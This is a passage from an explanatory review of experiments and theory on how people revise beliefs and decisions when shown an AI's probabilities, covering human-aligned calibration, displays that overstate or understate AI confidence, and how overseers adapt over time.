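Men gained 9.5 points from the 50% signal compared with no AI, and women gained 2.6. Men also gained more than women from the signal relative to the score after adjustment for applications, but in the simple percentages women gained more (6.0 points, against 3.7 for men). These results therefore don't justify giving men the signal and women the score. Specialists with less experience gained more than those with more experience, and so did those who thought they had little knowledge that the AI lacked, but neither difference was significant.

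The specialists also answered a question like those in Edwards's experiments, about a single chip drawn from one of two bags. Those who gave lower probabilities gained 6.4 points from the signal compared with having no AI, and the others gained 2.7, again not a significant difference. The paper's main text describes the first group as overreacting to evidence, but by the definition in its appendix, low answers indicate conservatism. If anything, then, the more conservative specialists gained more.

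*The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024) used a different task, judging ages from photographs, and found that AI helped less able people more than abler ones. Among people of equal ability, it helped those who judged their own ability accurately more. Martin later found a weaker version of this pattern among the radiologists. These traits help predict who benefits from an AI, but they do not show which display would suit each person.

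### How a recommendation changes beliefs

A much larger data set from the same task shows in detail how people respond to a yes-or-no recommendation. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Matthew Kovach, Daniel Martin and Gerelt Tserenjigmid showed 160 faces to each of 377 Americans. (DGP stands for "data-generating process", here the unexplained way the AI arrives at its recommendations.) For each face, participants stated the probability that the person was over 21. They then saw either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21" and could revise their answer. This produced 60,252 usable pairs of beliefs.

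| Belief that the person is over 21 | AI's recommendation | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | Over 21 | Less than 1 point |
| 40–50% | Over 21 | Up 8 points |
| 10% or less | Over 21 | Up 29 points, from about 3% to 32% |
| 50–60% | Under 21 | Down 8 points |
| 90% or more | Under 21 | Down 20 points, from 98% to 78% |

Recommendations changed firm beliefs most when they contradicted them and hardly at all when they confirmed them. Grether's rule fits this pattern badly. The AI labeled about 83% of the people who were over 21 as "Over 21", along with 30% of those who were not, a likelihood ratio of about 2.8. By Bayes' rule, that label should raise a 2.5% estimate that someone is over 21 to about 7%. Participants who started at 2.5% reached 32% on average, as if the ratio were 18. Those who started at about 45% reached only 53%, as if it were 1.4. In Grether's formula, b would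 have to be almost 3 for the first group of answers and 0.3 for the second.

Giving people's own beliefs a low weight (d) could reconcile these two figures by pulling extreme beliefs towards the middle, but it would pull them there whatever the AI recommended. With the values of b and d that fit both figures, someone who was 97.5% sure that a person was over 21 would fall to 75% after the AI agreed with them, whereas such people actually stayed where they were.

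Kovach and colleagues compare Grether's rule with two alternatives. Under the contraction rule, people move a fixed share of the way towards a typical belief that fits the recommendation. Under inertial updating, people whose belief already fits the recommendation keep it, and the others move part of the way to the nearest belief that fits. Suppose people think "Over 21" fits any belief above 62%, the point beyond which the average participant stopped responding to it. If people below that point move halfway to 62%, someone at 2.5% goes to 32% and someone at 45% goes to about 53%. Both figures are very close to the actual averages.

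Both alternatives predicted held-out answers better than a Grether-style rule. For individual participants, the contraction rule did about as well as a version of inertial updating with separate limits for each person.

The large revisions may partly be corrections of hasty answers, since half of the first answers took four seconds or less. Someone who quickly answers 2% may look again if the AI disagrees, but has no reason to if it agrees. A loan specialist who has studied an application for 40 seconds might revise a firm opinion much less. The averages could also combine people who kept their first answer with others who switched completely to the AI's side.

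A large change in belief often does not change the decision. Someone whose estimate of the chance that a person is at least 21 rises from 3% to 32% still thinks the person is probably under 21, while a rise from 45% to 53% reverses their answer. This resembles the loan experiment, where the yes-or-no signal did not improve accuracy when specialists had a low opinion of an applicant, but raised accuracy by almost 7 points compared with the full score when they were unsure. A designer who judged a signal by how far it moved people's beliefs could therefore choose one that changed few decisions.

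Every participant moved towards the AI's recommendations on average, and nearly all moved further when a recommendation contradicted them more strongly. But only 47% had a clear range of beliefs within which a confirming recommendation had no effect, and the limits of that range varied between people. Telling half of the participants how accurate the AI was made little difference to how they revised their beliefs. The recommendations raised participants' accuracy from 62% to 66%, although the AI was right 76% of the time.

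## Matching AI confidence to the overseer's confidence

A yes-or-no signal helped loan specialists who gave the AI's score too little weight. But an overseer who responds sensibly to an AI can still make poor decisions if the AI's probabilities fit badly with what the overseer already thinks about each case. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that this can happen even when the AI is perfectly calibrated.

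They call an overseer rational if higher confidence that a condition is present, whether the overseer's or the AI's, never makes the overseer less likely to act. For example, an official who suspends a payment when their own estimate and the AI's estimate of the chance of fraud are both 70% should also suspend it when both are 80%. People broadly use AI this way. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that each extra point of confidence in their own answer cut people's odds of adopting a conflicting AI recommendation by about 42%.

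### A calibrated AI that does not help

Suppose a benefits office wants to investigate a claim only if fraud is more likely than not. An AI reads each file and gives a fraud probability of either 20% or 40%. An officer reads the same file, interviews the claimant, and is either suspicious or not. The table shows how many of 1,000 claims are fraudulent.

| | AI gives 20% | AI gives 40% | All claims |
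|---|---|---|---|
| Officer suspicious | 80 of 100 (80%) | 180 of 400 (45%) | 260 of 500 (52%) |
| Officer not suspicious | 20 of 400 (5%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 40 of 500 (8%) |
| All claims | 100 of 500 (20%) | 200 of 500 (40%) | 300 of 1,000 (30%) |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, and the officer's suspicion is good evidence of fraud. But among the claims the officer suspects, those with the lower AI score are more often fraudulent. This could easily happen in practice. When the AI gives a claim 40%, the officer has usually noticed the same oddities in the file that raised the score. When it gives 20%, the file looks clean, so the suspicion probably comes from the interview.

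The best rule is to investigate only the suspicious claims that the AI scores at 20%. This leads to the right decision in 76% of cases, but it requires the officer to drop a suspicion because the AI's score is higher. The best rule that is rational in Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez's sense is to investigate every suspicious claim, which is right 72% of the time and which the officer could do without the AI.

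"Rational" has a narrower meaning here than in the X-ray study, where it would mean following Bayes' rule. A Bayesian who had seen the table would use the best rule. The proof therefore concerns what overseers are likely to work out when they see two confidence levels but not the table.

In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) study fixed rules for turning two calibrated probabilities into a decision, such as averaging them or following the more confident source. They prove that any such rule will sometimes be less accurate than the worse of the two sources, unless it essentially always follows the same one. However, the rule can safely follow either source when that source is completely certain.

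Their proof uses cases like this one. Two reviewers judge eight claims, six of them fraudulent. Both reviewers are unsure about the two honest claims, and each is also unsure about a different three of the frauds. Each reviewer gives a 60% probability of fraud to the five claims they are unsure about, three of which are frauds, and 100% to the rest. Both are perfectly calibrated, yet every claim that both rate at 60% is honest. An office could discover this only from data that include both reviewers' probabilities and the outcome for each claim.

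### The alignment condition

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call an AI aligned with an overseer if the following holds for any two groups of cases. If both the overseer and the AI are at least as confident in one group as in the other, the condition must be at least as common in that group. With h for the overseer's confidence and a for the AI's:

P(condition present | h, a) ≤ P(condition present | h′, a′) whenever h ≤ h′ and a ≤ a′

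The benefits office violates this condition, because the frequency of fraud among suspicious claims falls from 80% to 45% as the AI's score rises. If an AI is perfectly aligned, some rational rule makes the best possible use of the two confidence levels. If it is slightly misaligned, the loss is at most proportional to the largest violation. This guarantee is loose. If a right decision scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the office's violation of 35 percentage points would allow a loss of 87.5 percentage points, but the actual loss is four.

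One way to align an AI is to calibrate it separately at each level of the overseer's confidence, which is a form of multicalibration. In the benefits office, the officer would first record whether they were suspicious. The AI would then display 80% or 45% for suspicious claims and 5% or 20% for the others. The rule of investigating every claim above 50% would now be right 76% of the time.

However, the new numbers already include the officer's suspicion, so the officer should not count it again. That suspicion multiplies the odds of fraud by about 2.5, so an officer who applied it to a displayed 45% would reach 67% and wrongly investigate. The radiologists and the Danish doctors made this kind of error, so realigning an AI could replace the original problem with double counting unless overseers know to simply follow the number.

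### The card game

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez first looked for misalignment in existing data from 471 Americans, who dated paintings, recognized cities, detected sarcasm and guessed people's incomes with an AI's help. The AI for recognizing cities was close to aligned, and recognizing cities was the only task in which people with the AI did better than the AI alone. The AI for guessing incomes had the largest violation of alignment, about 30 points. This is weak evidence, because the tasks differ in many other ways and each had only about 32 questions, so a few odd questions could account for a violation.

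Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) then controlled the alignment in an experiment with 703 people recruited online, reported in *Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making*. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards. They guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the whole pile and gave their confidence that it was red. Then they saw the AI's probability that it was red and could revise both answers. Each correct final guess earned 12 pence, and each wrong one lost 12 pence.

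The AI was calibrated by design, but it could give the same estimate for different piles, such as 62% for both a pile that was 77% red and one that was 46% red. The researchers varied how closely the AI's confidence aligned with participants' confidence by changing which cards participants saw. The least aligned group saw too few red cards when the pile was redder than the AI's estimate, and too many when it was less red. These participants therefore tended to be more confident of red for the 46% pile than its contents justified, and less confident for the 77% pile. A second group saw cards with the opposite bias, which exaggerated the difference between the piles, and a third saw an unbiased selection.

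A fourth group saw cards selected in the same way as the least aligned group's, but with a realigned AI. To realign it, the researchers used games played by another 302 people, excluding 42 of them for unusual answers. They sorted these games into combinations of four levels of participant confidence and five ranges of AI confidence, then replaced the AI's number with the actual average share of red cards in each combination.

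| Cards shown | Largest alignment error | Accuracy before seeing the AI | Best possible accuracy from the cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 6 points | 68.1% | 73.9% |
| Biased away from the AI's number | 10 points | 67.3% | 69.0% |
| Biased towards the AI's number | 20 points | 66.2% | 68.6% |
| Biased towards it, with the realigned AI | 12 points | 65.8% | 68.5% |

The researchers measured how often participants chose the more common colour in the pile after seeing the AI's estimate. Participants who had started with the wrong colour corrected it at least 15 percentage points more often in the two better-aligned groups than in the least aligned one, while those who had started with the right colour kept it one or two points less often. Better calibration cannot explain the benefit, because Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez report in a preprint of the study that the AI's average calibration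 error was lower in the least aligned group (3.6 points) than in the better-aligned groups (5.5 and 9.0 points).

But their theory does not fully explain the benefit either. It predicts that misalignment lowers the accuracy a rational person can reach, but in this game that limit was almost the same in every group. A simpler explanation is that participants in different groups made different mistakes. When the visible cards were biased away from the AI's number, they misled people mainly about piles for which the AI favoured the right colour, so the AI could correct them. In the least aligned group, a 46% red pile could look mostly red while the AI gave 62%, and the participant could not tell from the screen that both were wrong. Part of the 15-point difference may therefore reflect how often the AI and the participant were wrong together, which is related to alignment but distinct from it.

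Realigning the AI is a fairer test, because the cards were biased in the same way. Realignment cut the largest alignment error from 20 points to 12 and the average error by about two-thirds. Participants' final choice of colour was right about two points more often, whether they had started with the right or the wrong one. The evidence is strong for those who started right, but the estimated odds that realignment helped those who started wrong are only 2.6 to 1. The researchers excluded 17 of 102 people from the least aligned group for unusual answers to check questions, but only 9 of 100 from the realigned group, and such a small gain could partly reflect that difference.

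### Learning the best rule from experience

An overseer who worked with the same AI for long enough might learn even the odd rule that suits the benefits office. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) calculates how alignment affects how hard such rules are to learn. In each case, a hypothetical learner sees the AI's confidence and their own, decides, and then finds out the right answer. The learner's regret is the total value lost over T decisions, compared with using the best rule from the start.

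Without alignment, the learner has to discover separately whether to act for each combination of the two confidence levels. With four levels of their own confidence and 13 AI values, there are 52 combinations. However clever the learner's method, in some situations the expected regret will be at least proportional to:

√(own confidence levels × AI values × T)

Under perfect alignment, the best rule is a cutoff on the AI's number for each level of the learner's own confidence, so there are only four cutoffs to learn. Every outcome also helps to compare many possible cutoffs at once. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give a method whose expected regret is at most proportional to:

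√(own confidence levels × T × log T)

This bound does not depend on how many confidence values the AI uses. Going from 10 values to 100 would raise the general bound about threefold but leave this one unchanged. If the learner distinguishes few enough levels of their own confidence relative to the number of decisions, the bound does not depend on the number of levels either.

These results assume two possible outcomes, two possible actions, and an AI whose behaviour and alignment stay the same. They also assume that the learner sees the outcome whatever they decide. That holds for a doctor who starts antibiotics before the culture comes back, but not for a bank, which never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

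The learner is also an algorithm, and nobody has shown that people learn faster with an aligned AI. Corvelo Benz and colleagues replayed data from the card game and the four online tasks in random order. Methods that assumed alignment had lower regret than one that did not, except in the income task. They did well despite imperfect alignment because they need only a weaker condition. At each level of the person's own confidence, the outcome must become more common as the AI's number rises. The income data clearly violated this condition, and so does the benefits office, where an officer who looked for the best cutoff would never find the best rule, however many claims they handled.

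### Overstating the AI's confidence

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, had already found that people sometimes do better with an AI that overstates its confidence. They used the same four online tasks. Participants marked an answer on a slider, saw the AI's answer on the same scale, and could then change their own. About half the time they left it unchanged. The researchers trained a model to predict when people would change their answers and by how much, then used it to choose how to display the AI's answers so that people's final answers should improve. The chosen display made the AI look much more confident without ever changing which answer the AI favoured.

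They tested it with 50 new American participants per task, and accuracy rose in nearly all the tasks. Among British participants, accuracy rose by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities compared with the original display.

The AI's answers were actually averages of earlier participants' responses, and they were more accurate than a typical individual's. The AI was right 90% of the time for paintings, compared with 64% for unaided people, and 78% of the time for sarcasm, compared with 73%. People gained more from the overstated display in the tasks where the AI was more accurate.

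In a further test with paintings, people were right 81.5% of the time when the display always showed the AI as almost certain, compared with 82.7% with the chosen display and 79.2% with the original. Only about 25 people saw each display, so these differences are uncertain. But the almost-certain display removed all information about the AI's confidence, yet it seems to have worked about as well as the chosen one. The chosen display therefore probably helped by getting people to follow a better source more often, rather than by helping them see when to follow it.

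The same display would do harm when the person is more likely to be right than the AI. Suppose an overseer and an AI disagree about 100 yes-or-no cases, and the overseer would normally keep their own answer. If the AI is right in only 35 of them, persuading the overseer to switch every time lowers the number of right answers from 65 to 35. Switching would raise it from 35 to 65 if the AI were right in 65. Vodrahalli and colleagues show that understating the AI's confidence can be best for people who are right more often than they think.

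When one kind of error is worse than the other, overstating confidence can also push a probability past the decision threshold of someone who reads it literally. The correction for probability weighting could do the same in the benefits office. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their display can mislead users, and they do not recommend it for practical use.

Alignment cannot be the reason the display worked, although Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez present their theory partly as an explanation of this finding. Alignment depends only on the order of the AI's probabilities, and the display stretched them without changing their order. The inverse-weighting correction that Nizri and colleagues tested also preserves the order. It assumes a fixed distortion, so it turns a calibrated 90% into the same higher number in every case, whatever the overseer thinks of that case. Realignment can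 show different numbers for two cases with the same AI score, and it can reverse the order of two scores, as it did for suspicious claims. But realignment would not help the official who accepts a probability of 90% and gives it too little weight.

### Data on one person or on a group

In the card game, the researchers realigned the AI using only data from other people, but the number each participant saw depended on their own stated confidence. Two people looking at the same pile could therefore see different numbers. Group data can be enough to realign the AI for someone the researchers have not studied, provided that people who state the same confidence have similar evidence for it.

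The card players all based their confidence on the same kind of evidence, but officials may not. Suppose one officer's suspicions come from interviews, while another's come from the file the AI has already read. When the AI gives 20% and the officer is suspicious, the chance of fraud might be 80% in the first officer's cases and 20% in the second's. If the office pooled equal numbers of these cases from each officer, it would show both of them an estimate of 50%, which is too low for the first officer's cases and too high for the second's.

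Fitting the display to each officer would take a lot of data. With the card game's 20 combinations, collecting 100 known outcomes for each would take 2,000 cases per officer, and each estimate could still have a standard error of up to five percentage points. The card-game researchers avoided much of this uncertainty because they knew the exact contents of every pile. The estimates would also go out of date if working with the AI changed the officers' own confidence, as it did for some novices in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026).

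Corvelo Benz and colleagues also suggest measuring how well several AI models align with the people who will use them, and choosing one that is both well aligned and accurate. Every overseer could then see the same display without stating their confidence first. Accuracy has to be part of the choice because an AI that gave every claim the average probability would be perfectly aligned and calibrated but useless.

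## How people adapt to the probabilities they are shown

Designers who fit a display to people's habits usually treat those habits as fixed. Vodrahalli and colleagues did this when they chose how far to overstate an AI's confidence, though they acknowledge that people may adapt to an AI and that changing its output may affect how they adapt. In several experiments, people who spent an hour or less with a set of probabilities began to read them differently, and sometimes also judged cases differently on their own.

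### Learning what an AI's confidence means

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn from experience to correct for a miscalibrated AI. In each of 50 trials, their 200 participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw which colour an AI had picked as the most common and how confident it was. They judged whether the AI was right and were immediately told the answer. The colours were in fact equally common and the AI was right half the time, so participants could beat chance only by learning how its confidence related to its accuracy.

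Each participant saw one of four kinds of confidence score.

| AI's confidence | Typical score when right | Typical score when wrong | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

Participants with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first, but only 19% by the end. They did as well as those with the standard AI, so the AI's consistent overconfidence did them no lasting harm in this task.

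However, the standard AI was not calibrated in the usual sense. The researchers' settings imply that its answers were right about 95% of the time when its confidence was 60%, and about 5% of the time when its confidence was 40%. In every group, the best strategy was to accept the AI's answers on one side of a cutoff, which would have been right 97% of the time. Learning a cutoff is easier than learning what each probability means.

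Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula much like Grether's:

log odds that the AI is right, in the person's view = b + w × log odds of the AI's stated confidence

Here b is baseline trust, which raises or lowers the person's belief that the AI is right at every level of confidence, and w is sensitivity to the AI's confidence. Participants started with an average b of 0.60 and w of 0.69, so they treated a stated 50% as about 65% and a stated 90% as about 89%. After each trial, both values change in proportion to how surprising the outcome was. Suppose someone with these starting values sees the overconfident AI give a wrong answer with 80% confidence, which they had believed was 83% likely to be right. With the learning rates estimated for that group, b falls from 0.60 to 0.22 and w from 0.69 to 0.63, so the next time the AI states 80%, they treat it as 75%.

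By the last trial, baseline trust had fallen to −1.9 with the overconfident AI and risen to 2.5 with the underconfident one, while sensitivity had risen to almost 3 in both groups. Someone with the values for the overconfident AI starts to believe it at a stated confidence of about 66%, close to the best cutoff of 73%. These values don't measure belief alone, because participants answered only "correct" or "wrong" and the model treats the frequency of their answers as their belief. For example, a person who thinks the AI is 70% likely to be right and therefore always answers "correct" will seem almost certain that it is right.

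The reversed scores were much harder to learn. In that group, 44% of participants were still right at most 60% of the time in the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. The rest learned to treat high confidence as a bad sign. Officers might have similar trouble in the benefits office where suspicious claims with the lower AI score were more often fraudulent.

The dot task was also unusually well suited to learning, because participants saw the correct answer immediately after every trial and had no other evidence to consider. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) found that only 26% of participants with an overconfident AI, and 29% of those with an underconfident one, noticed the miscalibration. Most considered the AI's confidence appropriate. Participants followed the overconfident AI's advice in 70% of cases, compared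 with 57% for a well-calibrated AI. An overseer who seldom learns how a case turned out is probably more like these participants than those in the dot task.

### The range of probabilities a person is used to

Li and Steyvers' participants learned what a number meant. Frydman and Jin (2023), in *On the Source and Instability of Probability Weighting*, found that experience also changes the weight people give to a probability, even when its meaning is clear. They recruited 750 people online and analysed the answers of 532. Participants stated the guaranteed sum they found as attractive as a given chance of winning $25. In the first 30 gambles, some people saw mostly middling chances and others mostly low, high or extreme ones. The groups the researchers compared then saw the same six test gambles.

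Someone who takes probabilities at face value and values each dollar equally would add $0.25 for every extra percentage point. When the test chances were between 38% and 62%, people used to mid-range chances added $0.30 per point and people used to extreme ones added $0.18. When the test chances were between 11% and 31%, people used to low chances added about $0.15 per point and people used to mid-range ones about $0.05. The difference for high chances went in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

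Frydman and Jin explain this with efficient coding, a theory from neuroscience in which the brain represents values more precisely when it expects to encounter them. Halfway through the first 30 gambles, participants already said they expected the next gamble to have probabilities like those they had been seeing. Participants who expected probabilities in a given range were also more sensitive to differences within that range.

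Tong, Hoang and colleagues (2025) reach a different conclusion about the mechanism in *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function*. Their 26 participants estimated the percentage of dots of one colour in a series of pictures. Two percentages were especially common, and the estimates shifted towards whichever was nearer. The best-fitting model combined a stable tendency to represent probabilities most precisely near 0% and 100% with expectations that adapted to the pictures within one session.

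These two results imply opposite things for an overseer. Suppose a loan officer mostly sees default risks of around 5%. If Frydman and Jin's result applies, the officer will become more sensitive to the difference between 3% and 8%. If Tong and colleagues' result applies, the officer will treat both numbers as closer to 5% than they are. The gambles are more like an AI's display, because participants read the probability as a number instead of estimating it from a picture. Either way, a weighting function measured with gambles from across the whole scale may not describe someone who mostly sees a narrow range of probabilities. A display that stretches the AI's probabilities also changes which numbers the overseer gets used to, so it might alter the weighting function it was designed to correct.

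### Novices who became less certain

People can also pick up a habit from an AI and keep it after they stop using the AI. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, 300 novices judged the probability that a white blood cell was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer when there are too many. For the first 100 cells, they learned the truth after each judgement. For the next 100, they saw an AI's prediction instead. Finally, they judged 180 cells without seeing either. Better probabilities gave them a better chance of a $4 bonus.

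Everyone saw the output of the same AI, which was right about 94% of the time, and everyone knew this figure. But the researchers displayed the output in three ways, each to 100 people:

- The original probabilities were under-extreme, because the researchers had trained the AI to reproduce the average probability judgements of skilled annotators, who were less certain than an AI this accurate should be.
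- The recalibrated probabilities matched the AI's accuracy, so more than 80% of them were at most 10% or at least 90%.
- The categorical display gave only "blast" or "non-blast".

The main measure was calibration error. The researchers sorted each person's judgements into five ranges, compared the average stated probability in each range with the share of cells that really were blasts, and averaged the squared differences, so a score of zero is perfect. They also fitted a line that predicts the log odds that a cell is a blast from the log odds of the stated probability. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 indicates over-extremity, meaning that the person expressed more certainty than the outcomes justified.

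| Display | Calibration error before | Calibration error after | Slope before | Slope after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (under-extreme) | 0.063 | 0.041 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| Recalibrated | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Categorical | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.29 | 0.33 |

Only the original display clearly improved calibration. It reduced error by an estimated 0.020, and the margin of error excludes reductions smaller than 0.011. The average gap between the probabilities these novices stated and the actual frequencies shrank from about 21 percentage points to 16. Cells that a novice rates 90% likely to be blasts are blasts about 65% of the time with a slope of 0.29 and 77% of the time with a slope of 0.55, so these novices were still too certain, but much less so.

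The display they learned this from was a poor description of the AI, with a calibration error of 0.036, compared with 0.005 for the recalibrated version.

### A general reduction in certainty

The evidence suggests that the novices lowered their certainty about everything, rather than learning which cells are hard to classify and becoming less certain about those.

If the participants had learned which cells were hard, their judgements should have separated blasts from other cells better. Resolution measures this separation, from 0 for judgements that carry no information to 0.25 for judgements that separate the two kinds perfectly. It rose from 0.058 to 0.068 with the original display, but this gain was not reliably larger than in the other groups. The share of cells judged on the correct side of 50% rose by three or four percentage points in every group.

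The researchers also adjusted each person's judgements to remove general over-extremity, then compared their spread before and after the person saw the AI. If half of a set of cells are blasts, calibrated judgements that are always 10% or 90% are at least as useful at any decision threshold as calibrated judgements of the same cells that are always 30% or 70%. If a novice had merely pulled every judgement towards 50% by the same factor on the log-odds scale, the adjustment would undo this and the spread would not change. If the novice had learned which cells deserved more certainty, the spread would increase. It increased only slightly, and by about as much with the categorical display, which contained no information about certainty. The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance and judged the result from graphs, so it adds only moderate support.

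A general reduction in certainty can still improve decisions. Suppose a novice with the initial slope of 0.29 rates a cell at 5%. Such cells are blasts about 30% of the time. If the novice's slope rises to 0.55 only because they become less certain, they will rate the same cell at about 17%. The novice would now send the cell for examination if the clinic's threshold were 10%, but still would not if it were 50%.

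The benefit also varied a lot between novices. The slope rose by 0.26 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.26. If the changes follow a bell curve, roughly one novice in six stayed as extreme or became more so. The experiment lasted a single session, so it does not show how long the improvement lasts.

### Confidence that drifts towards the AI's

An AI's confidence can also make people's calibration worse. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, asked 270 people to predict from personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and to rate their confidence. Participants made 40 predictions alone, 40 with an AI and 40 alone again. When working with the AI, they gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. The AI was right 80% of the time, with an average confidence of 80.4%, while participants were right about 64% of the time without its help.

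Participants' average confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's while they worked with it, and about 70% of that shift remained when they worked alone again. Their accuracy did not change. The shift was similar whether the AI advised them, shared the decision with them or made it while they watched. It was weaker among participants who learned after each prediction whether they had been right.

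This made calibration worse for most participants. While working with the AI, 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards its confidence took them further from their own accuracy. Only 25 were both overconfident and more confident than the AI, and would benefit from moving towards it. The other 44 were underconfident, and could benefit from moving part of the way. When the AI acted as an adviser, participants with worse calibration more often kept a wrong answer that the AI could have corrected.

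All the participants saw the same AI, which makes the cause harder to establish. Practice alone might have made people more confident. Li and colleagues point out that some people who started above the AI's level became less confident, but unusually high scores tend to fall on a second measurement anyway. A comparison group that worked without an AI, or with a less confident one, would help show whether the AI caused the change. The blood-cell experiment randomly assigned people to different levels of AI certainty, and it provides stronger evidence that people can adopt an AI's lower certainty. It provides no evidence of upward drift, because the slope did not change in the group that saw the recalibrated, very certain display. Those novices were already very certain, with almost half of their judgements at 10% or lower, or 90% or higher, but they still had room to become more certain.

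### Corrections that outlast the distortion

If a designer measures how overseers respond to an AI and corrects for it, the correction may soon be out of date. Suppose an official in the benefits office starts from even odds and gives the AI's evidence half its proper weight on the log-odds scale. The designer compensates by doubling the log odds on the display, so a calibrated 75% appears as 90%. The official arrives at 75%, below the office's threshold of 83%, and rightly lets the payment continue.

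After a year of seeing the AI do well, the official gives the AI's evidence 80% of its proper weight. With the same display, they now reach 85% and wrongly suspend the payment. Without the correction, they would have reached 71% and let the payment continue. Acceptance could plausibly grow this much, since the radiologists who checked scans for blood clots rejected far fewer of the AI's flags by the second year.

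The correction could also wear off. If the official learns that only 75% of the claims displayed at 90% are fraudulent, they may discount the displayed number, as participants in the dot task learned to do with the overconfident AI. If they still give the AI's evidence half its weight, their estimate will be 63%, the same as if they had been shown the original number.

How officials adapt depends partly on feedback. An official who sees outcomes can learn that the AI is good, which is a reason to rely on its numbers more, but also that the numbers are exaggerated, which is a reason to discount them. Measuring an official's response once, before the display goes into use, cannot show how the official will eventually respond to it.

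### Supporting the decision or training the person

Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, analyse a related choice mathematically. In their example, an algorithm chooses which of three tests a doctor uses to predict a patient's risk. The doctor weights each result by how much they think the test matters, and wrong weights cause errors. Leaving out a test also causes an error, which is larger for more informative tests.

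| Test | True weight | Doctor's weight | Error without the test | Error with the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.0025 |

For a single patient, the algorithm should choose tests 2 and 3, which gives a total error of 0.0925. Adding test 1, the most informative test, would raise the error to 0.2525 because the doctor greatly overrates it.

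Suppose the doctor learns a test's true weight after using it once. If the algorithm uses only tests 2 and 3, the error falls to 0.09 and stays there, because the doctor never learns to use test 1. If it uses all three tests, the error is 0.2525 for the first patient and zero for every patient after that. With three or more patients, using all three tests gives a lower total error. Using only tests 2 and 3 is better only if the designer discounts the future so heavily that each patient counts for less than about 64% as much as the one before.

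Noti and colleagues prove that the algorithm should choose more informative tests when the designer is more patient or the doctor learns more efficiently. A calibrated probability that overseers currently misread may resemble an informative test that the doctor has not yet learned to use. Replacing it with a number that suits how they read probabilities now could help immediately but leave them unable to use the better information. The comparison holds only if overseers see enough outcomes to learn from, which the model assumes.

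The experiments with AI confidence suggest a similar conflict. Vodrahalli and colleagues improved people's immediate decisions by overstating the AI's confidence, while the blood-cell novices improved their later judgements after seeing understated confidence. The tasks differed, and the novices never used the AI to make a decision, so nobody has shown that one display has both effects on the same people. But understated confidence would probably be a poor aid for a live decision, because someone who took it literally would give too little weight to an AI that is right 94% of the time.

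The inverse-weighting correction also addresses the opposite of the novices' problem. It would have changed a 90% on their screens to 97%, closer to the very certain display from which they learned nothing. An overseer can have both problems, in which case a display that helps with one may worsen the other.

Li and colleagues suggest giving overconfident users an AI that expresses less confidence. The blood-cell researchers also propose adapting the display to the learner, but they argue that the calibrated probability should remain available and that any change made for teaching should be explicit. A hospital could do both by showing lowered confidence in practice cases and calibrated probabilities for real patients. The confidence shown in practice would have to rise as trainees improved, because the lowered figures would teach someone who was already right 94% of the time to be too unsure.

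## What a different display for each overseer would require

Trainees can see different numbers for the same practice case because nobody acts on those numbers. With real cases, a designer would first have to measure how each overseer weighs probabilities. The organization would then have to work with several numbers for the same case.

### Measuring one person's curve

Gonzalez and Wu collected 165 certainty equivalents from each of ten participants. Their two-parameter formula, which separates the slope of a weighting curve from its height, fitted the participants well, but with quite different slopes and heights. Kamada and colleagues later asked 165 questions about AI accuracy.

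Measuring a person's probability distortion takes many questions because people's answers are noisy. Suppose the value someone puts on a 90% chance of $100 varies by about $10 each time they are asked. From one answer, a researcher cannot distinguish a person who takes the 90% at face value ($90) from one with a curvature of 0.71 (about $79). Averaging 16 answers reduces the error to $2.50, but the researcher also needs answers for other probabilities and sums. At 20 seconds each, 165 questions take 55 minutes.

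The best evidence that the results are meaningful for individuals comes from Glöckner and Pachur (2012), who fitted prospect theory to each participant's choices in two sessions a week apart. All the parameters were correlated between sessions, and personal parameters predicted people's choices better than fixed ones did. *Measuring the Time Stability of Prospect Theory Preferences* (2012) compared 86 people's parameters over a longer gap of a month and found them remarkably stable on average, but significantly unstable in a third of the individuals.

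Small errors in the measured curvature can make a corrected display badly wrong. To make a calibrated 90% count as 90%, the display would have to show 95% (about one exception in 19 cases) to someone with a curvature of 0.8 and 99% (about one in 88) to someone with 0.6. An overseer's display would therefore be badly wrong if their measured curvature changed from 0.6 to 0.8 within a month.

The parameters for how a person values money and how they weigh probabilities can also partly compensate for each other, so a researcher who confuses the two can still predict that person's choices between gambles quite well. But only the probability weighting would carry over to a fraud case, so the same mistake would make a correction to the display inaccurate.

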